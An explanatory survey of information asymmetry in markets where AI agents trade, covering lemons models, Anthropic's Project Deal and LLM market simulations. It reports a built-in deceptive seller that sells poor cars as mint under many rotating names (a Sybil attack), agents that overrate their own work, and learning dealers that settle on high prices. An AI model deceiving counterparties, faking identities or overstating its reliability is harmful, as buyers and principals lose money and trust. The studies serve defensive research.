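# Information asymmetry and partial observability among AI agents: effects on markets and cooperation

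## What it means for agents to see different information

Information asymmetry means that one party to an exchange knows something relevant that another party does not. Its best-known treatment is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, whose sellers usually know more about them than buyers do. Partial observability, a wider notion from the study of automated decision-making, means that an agent sees only part of the state of its world. Someone else may see the rest, or nobody may. Both notions now apply to trade between AI systems. An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions, such as setting prices or accepting offers, as well as writing text. It sees its world as text (its instructions, the messages it receives and the output of its tools), so two LLM agents that meet in a market have nearly always read different things.

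Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a small example. In December 2025 the company had agents running on its Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the answers went into the instructions of that person's agent. No human stepped in after that. The agent for an employee called Rowan advertised for a bike and mentioned a budget of up to $100. Celine's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair for $75. Rowan's agent bid $55, pointing to the tyres and the latch. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

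Rowan and Celine are the principals here, a principal being the person, firm or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. What an agent cannot see in a deal like theirs may be any of five things:

- The quality of the good. Celine could go and look at the latch. Rowan's agent had a description.
- The other side's conduct. Nothing in the chat could show whether Celine would bring the bike to the handover in the state her agent had described.
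- The other side's reservation price, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Celine's agent never named its floor. Rowan's agent did announce a budget, but what Rowan had to spend is a different number from what this particular bike was worth to him.
- The other side's intentions. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and another wanted above all to seem nice to colleagues. The agents across the table saw offers, not instructions. In less friendly markets the hidden intention may be a plan to break the agreement.
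- Facts about a shared task. Agents that want the same outcome may each hold only a piece of what they need. In the same market an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, apparently because neither agent in the sale knew about the first one.

Differences in skill are easy to mistake for differences in information. In a parallel run of the market, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented Celine and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, which was $27 less than the larger model got. Both models worked from the same interview, so a difference in information doesn't explain the gap. The bike is an extreme case. Over the 161 items that sold at least twice, the larger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, lists unequal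 information alongside unequal ability to use it, and notes that information gaps can widen over repeated dealings.

### Surplus, efficiency and harm

Suppose a bike is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller. The surplus, or total gain from the trade, is 4. The price only determines how they split it. At a price of 8, each gains 2, and at a price of 9, the seller gains 3 and the buyer gains 1. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything. Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise. If 100 such pairs meet and 75 trade, they realise 300 out of 400, so efficiency is 75%.

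Harm, as distinct from inefficiency, is the loss that falls on the less informed party. Suppose the bike has a bent frame that only the seller knows about, and is really worth 3 to the buyer and 1 to the seller. At a price of 8, the seller gains 7 and the buyer loses 5, but the trade is still efficient because it creates a surplus of 2. If the buyer is instead so wary that it turns down a sound bike, it suffers no harm, but the whole surplus of 4 is lost. A market can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines exploitation in a way that is close to this idea of harm, as an agent acting on information that others lack, gaining by it, and leaving the others or the group worse off.

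An agent's type is a fixed private fact about it, such as its quality, costs or aims. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) consider an item whose quality is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The buyer and seller each have a private type, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which is how much they care about quality. The item's value to each is their type times its quality, so an item worth 1/2 to its seller could have quality 2 and a seller of type 1/4, or quality 1 and a seller of type 1/2. The seller knows the quality and names a price, which the buyer sees and then accepts or rejects. If both knew the quality and both types, they would trade whenever the buyer cared more about quality than the seller, and the surplus would average 3/2 × 1/6 = 1/4.

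An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Suppose sellers who value their item at v ask 2/3 + v/2 if v is at most 1, and 1 + v/2 if it is higher. Only an item of quality 2 can be worth more than 1 to its seller, so buyers take any price above 3/2 as proof of that quality. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because a seller with v = 1 gains by passing for a seller of quality 2. Asking the prescribed 7/6 brings in 49/48 on average (counting the value of the item if it stays unsold), while asking just over 3/2 brings in about 9/8. In the equilibrium that Durvasula and Roughgarden work out, the lowest price that signals high quality rises to about 1.96, which is high enough to make imitation unprofitable. Hardly any buyer accepts at that price, and the average surplus is 1/6, an efficiency of two-thirds. Other equilibria of the same market are less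 efficient.

### Equal ignorance, and ignorance on one side

Durvasula and Roughgarden compare Akerlof's used cars with another classic case, oil companies bidding for drilling rights. The car seller knows the car's quality, but the buyer does not. None of the oil companies knows whether there is oil, and each has only its own geologists' estimate. Both cases involve partial observability, but one side knows the answer only in the used-car case. In the extreme case where everyone lacks the same information, there is partial observability but no asymmetry.

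Shared ignorance can be harmless. Suppose a bike is equally likely to be sound, worth 14 to the buyer and 11 to the seller, or faulty, worth 6 to the buyer and 1 to the seller. If neither side can tell which it is, the bike is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller on average. They trade at 8, and the surplus averages 4, the same as if both knew the bike's condition. If only the seller knows, a seller with a sound bike wants at least 11, but a buyer who can't tell the bikes apart will pay at most 10. Only faulty bikes are sold, and the average surplus falls to 2.5, even though the buyer knows as much as when both were ignorant. Economists call it adverse selection when sellers withdraw the better goods in this way.

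Labels in experiments do not always follow this distinction. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had LLM agents bargain over cheap groceries. Their example is a bag of rice for which the buyer would pay up to $2.00 and the seller would accept as little as $1.00. In one condition both agents knew both reservation prices, in another only the buyer did, in a third only the seller did, and in the last, called "both-unaware", each agent knew only its own. Despite its name, the last condition has an asymmetry in each direction rather than shared ignorance, because each agent knows a price that the other would like to know.

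Hidden information also differs in whether it exists before the deal or arises afterwards. The state of the bike's frame is settled when the agents agree on a price, but the seller chooses later how carefully to pack the bike. Hidden conduct after a deal creates moral hazard, the chance for one party to do less, or worse, than it agreed to. Inspection before the sale can reveal a bent frame but cannot prevent careless packing, so the buyer needs some way to check afterwards or a payment that depends on the result. Some services, such as many repairs, allow neither because the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the right treatment was given. These services are called credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) puts GPT-5.1 agents into such markets as experts and customers. The expert knows what the customer needs, which is a hidden fact, and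 what it actually did, which is hidden conduct. An intention, such as a plan to cheat, can exist before the deal but show only afterwards.

### The formal frame

Machine learning researchers usually model these situations as a partially observable stochastic game. Game theorists more often use a tree of moves called an extensive-form game, as *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making (Extended Abstract)* (2023) points out. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues define the partially observable stochastic game in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* as a list of seven items, ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩: the agents, the states, the probability of each starting state, each agent's actions, each agent's possible observations, a rule for how the state changes, and each agent's rewards.

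The simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) illustrates these terms. Its *agents* are twelve LLM sellers and twelve LLM buyers, who trade for 50 rounds. The *state* is everything about the market at a given moment: every listing with its text, price and real quality, every seller's reputation, and every buyer's past purchases. No trader sees all of it. A buyer's *observation* is a random sample of at most five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, plus a record of the buyer's own last ten purchases and the average quality it has received. The buyer does not see a car's real quality before paying. A buyer's *actions* are to bid on one listing or to pass, while a seller's include writing the description.

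The *transition* takes the market from one round to the next. Sales go through, buyers vote the sellers up or down, and each seller's reputation becomes the share of upvotes among the last ten votes. In the general definition, the transition is P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and gives the agents the observations o. The *reward* for a buyer is the car's real quality, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, times $50,000, minus the price. A buyer who pays $45,000 gains $5,000 if the car is in mint condition (quality 1) and loses $40,000 if it is actually in poor condition (quality 0.1).

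Observability is partial because different states can produce the same observation. Some seller names in this market belong to a single principal who sells poor cars as good ones. When the reputation of one name drops below 0.3, the principal abandons it and opens another, which starts at 0.8 like any new seller. A buyer who sees a reputation of 0.8 may be looking at an honest newcomer, an established trader with eight upvotes out of ten, or the principal's latest name.

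An agent in this position can at best hold a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states, and revise it as observations come in. This gets much harder with several agents. Bernstein and colleagues stress that agents who have seen different things have no common belief to reason from, and that each must also hold beliefs about what the others plan to do. The number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. Their test problem had two transmitters sharing one channel, with five states, and two actions and two observations per agent. Brute-force search completed three steps before it ran out of memory, and their better method completed four. Two dozen agents writing free text for 50 rounds are far beyond exact solution, so most of what researchers know about LLM agents in such markets comes from counting outcomes in simulations.

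If all agents in this framework share one reward, it becomes a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, which is a model of teamwork. Observability is full when every agent observes the whole state. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) classify several well-known cooperative LLM systems as fully observable because their agents share the state and history of the task. They describe partial observability as the more realistic case.

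### Degrees of observability

To say that an agent sees "more" can mean several things, and experimenters vary different ones.

The most obvious way agents' information can differ is in precision. In a bargaining experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, the supplier gets either a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry or confirmation that the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier. Durvasula and Roughgarden also study a seller who learns only whether quality is above or below some threshold. Imprecise information may also be biased. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the platform never observes whether a seller was honest and sees only complaints, which are both noisy and biased. Collecting more complaints averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

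An agent may also see a fact perfectly, but only some of the time. If each of the twelve car sellers has one listing up, a buyer who samples five of them sees any given listing with probability 5/12, or about 42%. The number of others an agent can see has a separate effect on how hard they compete. In a second market, Karten and colleagues let each consumer compare one, three or all five of the firms that sell a single good, and buy from the cheapest. Seeing more firms tells the consumer nothing about quality, but it determines whether a firm has to worry about its rivals' prices.

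Finding out a fact can also cost money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists hiring a car inspector as one of the ordinary costs of unequal information. In the trade with a surplus of 4, an inspection that costs 1 leaves 3 to share. If it cost 5, nobody would order it, and the effect would be the same as if the fact could not be observed. Agents could buy information from one another, too. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that has an offer of paid work and pays a third agent, which can see more of where the other robots are, to help it judge whether the price is fair.

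Finally, a fact's effects depend on who receives it. Economists call the deliberate choice of recipients information design, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) applies it to LLM agents, changing what each agent learns while keeping their roles and the rules fixed. Withholding information from one party can protect the others. In *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a market in fine-tuned language models, the seller knows the model's true style, but the platform does not. The platform knows which test prompts it will use, but the seller cannot see them and so cannot tailor its claims to them.

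### How artificial agents differ from people

The classical models assume that agents are people, each with one name, a mind that others cannot look into, and their own aims. AI agents differ in ways that change what can stay hidden. They can take on new identities with almost no effort, and in some runs of the used-car market one principal operated nine of the twelve seller names. Their behaviour can also be copied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI agents may often meet others built on the same chatbot, in which case an agent might reason that its counterpart will probably choose as it does. Sometimes one program can also read another's code before dealing with it. This reveals less when the program is an LLM, because its instructions are plain text but nobody can yet reliably read an intention from the numbers that make up the model.

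An LLM agent gets its aims from a prompt that its principal writes, but the prompt controls the agent less than one might expect. Anthropic compared participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining with the rest and found no statistically significant effect on prices after controlling for the higher asking prices that the aggressive sellers had set themselves. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* raises a related problem for anyone who designs market rules. Theory assumes a player who finds the best response to a rule, but an LLM that reacts to the wording of its prompt may not respond to the rule at all.

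In the grocery experiments that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran with five models, the agent that did *not* know the other's reservation price came out ahead every time, with an average share of the surplus between 58% and 70%. Bargaining theory predicts instead that an agent who knows both reservation prices will capture most of the surplus. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with an offer beyond what the other side could accept, while the informed agent made a milder opening offer and conceded more.

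## How hidden quality drives good sellers out

When only the seller knew which bikes were sound, the sound ones stayed off the market and the faulty ones still sold. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can do more damage than that. It can stop trade altogether, even where every sale would benefit both sides. (A lemon is American slang for a bad car.) The argument needs these premises:

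- Goods differ in quality, and each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.
- Owners know the quality of what they own. Buyers can't tell one good from another, so all goods sell at the same price.
- Buyers do know how quality is spread across the market, and can work out who would sell at a given price.
- An owner who dislikes the price can keep the good.
- Nothing a seller says or shows is reliable evidence, and buyer and seller will not meet again.

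Suppose a good's quality, q, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A seller values the good at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q. (This is Akerlof's model, except that the quality of his cars runs from 0 to 2.) If everyone could see quality, every good would be sold, and the average surplus would be 0.25.

Now suppose only the sellers can see quality. At any price p, sellers with q up to p offer their goods and the rest keep theirs. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers would be paying more than the goods are worth to them at any price, so nothing trades.

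Paying more doesn't help. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) works through the same numbers for paintings and finds that each extra dollar on the price raises the average value to buyers of the paintings on sale by only 75 cents. A higher price brings in better paintings, but all the worse ones are still for sale. The same effect makes a market unravel as the price falls. Buyers start by offering 0.75, a fair price for the average of all goods. Owners who value their goods at more than 0.75 withdraw, and the remaining goods are worth an average of 0.56 to buyers. When buyers lower their offer to 0.56, more owners withdraw, the average value falls to 0.42, and so on towards zero.

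### What a coarse label recovers

Suppose an inspector sorts the goods into n equal grades and buyers see only the grade. Grade k contains qualities from (k − 1)/n to k/n. The whole grade sells only if the price is at least k/n, the minimum that the owner of its best good will accept. The grade's average quality is (2k − 1)/2n, so buyers will pay up to 3(2k − 1)/4n. This reaches k/n when 6k − 3 ≥ 4k, or k ≥ 1.5, so every grade from the second upwards trades in full. Quality in the lowest grade starts at zero, as it did in the unlabelled market, and trade fails for the same reason.

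The surplus on a good is proportional to its quality, so goods with quality between 0 and x account for a share x² of the total. The lowest grade accounts for 1/n², and that is all the market loses:

efficiency = 1 − 1/n²

With one grade, which is the same as no label, efficiency is 0%. It rises to 75% with two grades, about 94% with four, and 99% with ten.

Coarse labels restore most of the trade here because a grade trades in full as long as its best good is no more than three times as good as its worst. That ratio is two in the second grade and smaller in each higher grade. The goods that stay unsold are also the ones whose sale would have created the least surplus.

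Both points depend on the assumed numbers. If buyers valued goods at 1.2q, the ratio could be at most 1.5, and efficiency would drop to 31% with two grades and 83% with four. If instead quality ran from 0.5 to 1, everything would sell without any label. The position of the cut also matters. A single pass mark at one-third gives an efficiency of 89%, better than two equal grades. Lowering it to one-quarter reduces efficiency to 50%, because the goods that pass then vary too much in quality and the best third of them withdraw.

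The inspector may also care about the number of trades or the price rather than efficiency. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) studies the public labels such an inspector would choose. In one example, three-quarters of goods are worthless to buyers and cost 1/8 to make, while the rest are worth 1 and cost 1/2. Exact labels are efficient, and under them only the good quarter sells. An inspector who wants more sales can put two-thirds of the good items in a middle grade with an equal number of worthless ones, and that grade sells at 1/2. Total sales rise from 25% of goods to about 42%, but the surplus falls by a sixth because the extra goods sold cost 1/8 each to make and are worth nothing to buyers. A platform that charges per transaction might prefer the labels with the middle grade.

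### Relaxing the premises

Buyers in Akerlof's market stay away because they reason correctly about who would sell to them. Naive buyers who took average quality to be 0.5 at any price would pay up to 0.75. Goods up to that quality would then sell, raising efficiency to 56%, but the buyers would lose on average, paying 0.75 for goods worth about 0.56 to them. Herweg and Müller (2013), in *Overconfidence in the Markets for Lemons*, similarly find that buyers who take a noisy signal of quality at face value can keep a market from closing but crowd out rational buyers.

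Sellers of good products withdraw when buyers will pay less than the product is worth to the seller, so a small rise in the share of bad products can drive them out. In another of Autor's examples, good used cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, and lemons are worth $1,000 and $800. If 40% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to buyers who can't tell the cars apart, which is just enough to keep the good ones on sale. If half are lemons, the average falls to $1,500, and only lemons sell.

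An AI provider with idle capacity may have less reason than a car owner to refuse a low price. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's model to LLM agents that hire one another through public registries. The listings state what an agent can do, but have no field for how often it gets the task right. In Mittal's model, a reliable provider stays as long as the price for an average one is better than its alternatives. But good quality can disappear even if every provider stays, because reliability costs money in computing and testing, and a provider that can't prove its reliability has no reason to keep paying for it.

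A small share of false labels does little damage, but a slightly larger share can stop all trade. In the two-grade market, suppose that some sellers in the bottom half, picked at random, label their goods top grade. If one in five of them does so, buyers will still pay 1, just enough to keep the best sellers in. Efficiency is 80%, slightly higher than with honest labels, because some lower-grade goods now sell too, but the buyers who get those goods pay 1 for something worth 0.375 on average. If one in four mislabels, the price falls to 0.75 and half the genuine top-grade sellers leave. Above one in four, no price works and nothing sells.

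Sellers who write their own labels have an incentive to cheat. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) proves that in a lemons market where every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner but some go unsold, no disclosure by the seller that would improve efficiency is credible. Someone other than the seller therefore has to do the inspecting in the graded market, or the seller needs a way to back up its claims, such as the signalling, screening and reputation that Mittal combines in a proposed "Trust Layer".

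The argument that hidden quality drives good sellers out is weaker when sellers trade repeatedly and later buyers learn about earlier deals. Akerlof pointed to brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. *Repeated Trading Transparency and Market Structure* (2024) models a seller who offers one unit every period and whose quality is hidden and never changes. Buyers' beliefs about that quality determine how much they will pay.

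The evidence for Akerlof's effect in used cars is weaker than the example's fame suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Adverse selection is overrated* (2006) quotes a study of one million dealer sales and trade-ins, which found an upper bound on the effect of adverse selection that was close to zero. Cars recently bought from a dealer also needed about as many repairs as comparable cars that had stayed with one owner. The study discusses sellers' concern for their reputations as a possible reason. An AI provider that can easily change its name has less reputation to protect than a dealer, who usually trades under one name for years.

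The remaining premise is that sellers know the quality of their goods. If neither side knows it, everything in the uniform market sells, as the bikes did, because a good is worth 0.5 on average to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer. It can also help if only a random share of sellers don't know the quality of their goods. If that share is below one in five, nothing trades. At one in five, these sellers bring enough good items to market to support a price of 0.5, and efficiency jumps to 40%. At one half, efficiency is 71%.

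Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, shows that having more uninformed sellers can make a market perform better or worse, depending partly on how large the gains from trade are. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, explains why the effect can go either way. Better-informed sellers make buyers warier, but those sellers may also change what they offer. By contrast, better information for buyers always improves trade in Levin's model, as long as demand falls as the price rises.

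### A provider that is wrong about itself

Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise a contract's indemnification clauses. The second agent runs on a small, cheap model and returns a fluent summary that misstates who indemnifies whom, with no sign of doubt. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong" and describes it as a faithful report of a mistaken belief.

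AI agents can overestimate the quality of work they review. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models, since superseded, attempted 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but the true success rate was 22%. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

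The estimates also barely separated good work from bad. When a successful repair and a failed one were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for successful and failed repairs alike, without separating them any better.

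Mittal's paper is inconsistent on whether adverse selection can occur when sellers don't know their own quality, because its formal model assumes that each provider observes its own type. Adverse selection requires a link between a seller's quality and its willingness to sell, so that an offer to sell suggests lower quality. A sincere mistake need not create that link. Suppose every seller in the uniform market believes that its own good has quality 0.8. They all hold out for 0.8, buyers will pay no more than 0.75, and nothing trades. The result looks like Akerlof's, but the sellers who refuse are no better than average, and the remedy is the opposite. Telling all the sellers that the average quality is 0.5 would open the market, and then telling each one its own quality would close it again.

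The way a buyer pays can even reverse this link, so that a seller's acceptance of a job becomes a sign of higher quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. In a separate test, most of the models could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. Under such a contract, an agent with that ability that has become cautious enough to decline jobs will tend to decline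 the ones it would have failed, so its acceptance is good news for the buyer.

In a market for AI services, adverse selection depends on what the company running an agent knows, because the company sets the price and decides whether to list the agent. The company may have complaints and test results that the model never sees. If it knows its agent's failure rate, Akerlof's argument applies in full, even if the model is sincere. If the company knows as little as the model, callers get average quality at an average price, and reliable providers don't leave over being underpaid, because they don't know their agents are worth more.

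A market can collapse even when sellers know only a little about their own quality. In an example from Durvasula and Roughgarden, sellers learn only whether their quality is below some threshold. The threshold could mark the bottom tenth, as if each company ran one test that only the worst tenth of agents fail. In one equilibrium, buyers then assume that any agent for sale has failed the test. The other nine-tenths of sellers can't get an acceptable price, and less than 1% of the possible surplus survives. The same market also has much better equilibria, so this collapse isn't certain. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that, under fairly general conditions, the worst equilibrium keeps at least a share π²/4e of the surplus, where π is the probability of the worst news a seller can receive and e is about 2.72, so the guarantee is weaker when that news is rarer.

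### Errors along a chain

Agents can also misjudge their own quality when they delegate. Mittal's planner asks agent A to extract the obligations from a contract. A has B summarise the clauses, and B has C resolve the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85³). With ten agents, that falls to about 20%. Even if A knows its own error rate exactly, it can badly misjudge the quality of what it sells because it can't see how reliable B and C are.

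Overclaiming also compounds. If each of the three agents advertises 95% accuracy, a planner who believes them expects a correct answer 86% of the time.

The 61% figure assumes that the agents fail independently. If all three fail on exactly the same inputs, the chain is as reliable as one agent, at 85%. If their failures never coincide, the chain is right only 55% of the time, the lower limit that Mittal recommends for planning when nobody knows how the errors are related. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable, but they also make a second opinion less useful. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

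A check is more useful if it does not share the agents' weaknesses. If such a check caught and corrected half the errors at each step, each agent's effective reliability would rise to 92.5% and the chain's to 79%.

### Fraud, ordinary risk and moral hazard

Only some bad contract summaries involve adverse selection. If both the caller and the agent know that the agent gets one summary in twenty wrong, and the price allows for it, a bad summary is an ordinary risk of the deal and does not drive better agents away.

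Fraud means that a provider lists a skill it knows it lacks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes adverse selection in similar terms, as a hidden type that lets an agent misrepresent itself to get better terms. But nobody in the uniform market has to lie. Owners only accept or refuse a price, so banning false claims would not bring good sellers back. Fraud can still trigger adverse selection, as the mislabelled goods did. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as buyers' losses, and in that model the cost consists entirely of lost trade.

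Moral hazard arises only after the deal, for example when a capable provider switches to a cheaper model.

A seller can also secretly choose the quality of its good before the deal. In *Endogenous Lemon Markets*, Lichtig and Weksler (2023) let a seller choose between a good that is certain to have quality 1 and a gamble between quality 0 and quality 2 at even odds. Any good is worth 1/2 more to buyers than to the seller. The safe option would always lead to a sale, but the seller gambles because it can keep a good of quality 2 and sell one of quality 0 to buyers who can't see the difference. Buyers expect this and pay only 1/2. The seller's hidden choice thus produces the low-quality goods that Akerlof took as given, and half the surplus is lost.

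## Artificial buyers and sellers when quality is hidden

The buyers in Akerlof's market reason correctly about who would sell at each price, and the market still fails. Artificial buyers may avoid that failure by trusting sellers too much, but lose money as a result. Or they may be so wary that they reject good offers as well as bad ones. Researchers have looked for both problems in three simulated markets. In the first, LLM agents buy used cars from sellers who may be lying. In the second, simple learning programs sell a financial asset to clients who know more about it than the programs do. In the third, the buyers are people, who choose among AI systems that may or may not work.

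### One seller, many names

In the used-car market that Karten and colleagues built, a deceiver passes off poor cars as good ones under 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the twelve seller names. It writes in different styles under different names, such as formal, casual or technical, so that the listings don't seem to come from one author. Gemini 3 Flash plays all the sellers. The buyers run on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, all of which now have successors. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times.

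Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to defeat a system that tracks names. It works if a name with a bad reputation is easy to replace, as it is here. If a new name's rating of 0.8 works like eight upvotes out of ten, the name can collect at least six downvotes before its rating falls below 0.3 and it can no longer be used. Six cars sold at $45,000 each bring in $270,000 but are worth $30,000 to their buyers.

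In a field experiment on eBay, Resnick, Zeckhauser and Swanson found that human buyers would pay an established seller about 8.1% more than a new one, and that one or two negative ratings made no difference to what they would pay a new seller. On a $45,000 car, 8.1% is roughly $3,600, much less than the $40,000 or so that a seller can add to the price by passing off a poor car as a mint one.

The LLM buyers kept the deceiver's share of revenue well below its share of seller names. With three of the twelve names (25%), it took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine (75%), it took 10% to 17%, and it took the least from Gemini buyers. The buyers could have done better still if they had systematically used seller ratings, which stayed near perfect for honest sellers but fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 for the deceiver's names.

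Deceptive sales can cause buyers heavy losses even when they make up a small share of revenue. At a price of $45,000, one poor car sold as mint cancels the gains from eight honest purchases, so buyers lose money overall once more than one car in nine is misrepresented this way. With six deceptive names, the Gemini buyers' total surplus was deeply negative.

Trading also declined, from about ten bids per round when the deceiver had three names to six when it had nine. Part of this decline reflects fewer honest sellers, because the deceiver replaces one with each name it takes over. If every seller lists one car, about 16% of buyers see no honest car among their five when the deceiver has nine names, compared with none when it has three. That would account for fewer than two of the four lost bids. The rest could be due to suspicion or to buyers having fewer honest cars to choose from.

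### Teaching a buyer to be suspicious

Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a sceptical prompt that warned buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, had them review their own past decisions, and gave the usual price range for each grade, from $2,500–$9,000 for a poor car to $42,500–$50,000 for a mint one. With Gemini buyers and a deceiver using six names, the prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30%. The number of trades barely changed, and the buyers' surplus rose to near break-even.

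Buyers can use the price ranges to spot a clumsy fraud, such as a car advertised as fair but priced as good. The ranges don't help when a seller advertises a poor car as mint and charges a mint price. To catch that, a buyer has to rely on ratings, its own history or something odd in the text.

The other remedy was to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning as one of twelve buyers. Its reward was based 40% on detecting the deceiver, 30% on its own surplus and 30% on the health of the market. The number of deceptive names rose from three to about seven as the model improved. After training, its detection rate was 92%, up from 88%, and its rate of purchases from the deceiver was 11%.

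The trained buyer's rate of honest purchases was only 17% to 33%. Karten and colleagues do not define that rate precisely. If it is the share of the honest listings the buyer saw that it went on to buy, the ceiling is just under 50%, because with seven deceptive names a buyer sees about two honest cars a round and may buy only one. Some honest cars are also bad value, since a poor one is worth $5,000 and may cost $9,000. Even so, the trained buyer probably passed up many worthwhile cars.

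The published results don't show how much the ratings helped. Karten and colleagues planned 24 runs for each buyer model, half of them with ratings hidden, but report results only for the half with ratings visible. Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, an independent version of the market that anyone can run, also comes with no results for hidden ratings. Comparing runs with and without visible ratings would show whether buyers can spot a fraud from the description and price alone. This matters because the deceiver can reset its rating but has to keep writing descriptions.

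Karten and colleagues also did not test whether an LLM seller instructed only to make money would start to lie. They built the deception into the sellers, so they measured how well buyers defend themselves.

### Dealers that learn from their losses

The car buyers have either a warning in words or general knowledge of used-car sellers' reputation. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, study traders who have neither. In their market, the buyer is better informed than the sellers. Two dealers sell an asset that will pay either 0 or 4, with equal probability. A client's valuation is that payoff plus a personal need for the asset, which averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. The client knows this valuation and buys from the dealer with the lower price if that price is below it. The dealers learn the payoff only afterwards.

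Suppose that the dealers charge 2, the average payoff. About 66% of clients buy when the asset pays 4, but only 34% when it pays nothing. The assets that the dealers actually sell are therefore worth 2.62 on average, and they lose 0.62 on each sale. Raising the price to 2.62 doesn't quite solve the problem, because the clients who still buy at that price are slightly more likely to be buying an asset that pays 4. The dealers break even at the price that equals the average payoff of what they sell at that price:

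price = E(payoff | the client buys at this price)

The Glosten–Milgrom price here is 2.68. In the textbook analysis, competition between two dealers is enough to reach it.

Colliard and colleagues' dealers can't do this calculation. Each is a Q-learning program, far simpler than an LLM. It keeps a table of 139 possible prices, from 1.1 to 14.9, with an estimate of each price's profit per client. Usually it quotes the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random. After each client, it moves the estimate for the price it quoted 1% of the way towards the profit it just made. Random picks become rarer over time and total about 90 per price over a run of a million clients. Colliard and colleagues repeated the run 1,000 times.

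The table does not represent the clients or what they know, yet the dealers learn not to sell too cheaply. A dealer that sells at 2 gains 2 if the asset pays nothing and loses 2 if it pays 4, and the losses come almost twice as often as the gains. The dealer's estimate for that price falls below zero, so it tries another. In a comparison market, clients' valuations had the same range but were unrelated to the payoff. Dealers there settled on lower prices, so the dealers in the first market had adjusted to adverse selection by charging more.

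The programs then overshot, settling at an average price of 4.97 and above 2.68 in all 1,000 runs. They fail to learn that cutting the price would raise their profit. Collusion in the usual sense can't be the reason, because the programs keep no record of past prices and so cannot punish a rival for a price cut. If both dealers charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A dealer that cut its price to 4.9 would make all the sales and earn an average of 0.59. But a single client is weak evidence of this, because at 4.9 about 70% of clients don't buy, and the profit on the rest is either 0.9 or 4.9, depending on the payoff.

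The rival's price is also changing while the dealer learns. When Colliard and colleagues fixed the rival's price at 5, the remaining learner learned to undercut it at 4.9, after about 46,000 clients on average. More random tries would also bring prices down, but the dealers' owners have little reason to pay for them, because trying bad prices loses money and a dealer that learns to undercut eventually leads its rival to do the same. In HEC Paris' summary of the study, *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers say that learning more competitive prices could take billions of trades.

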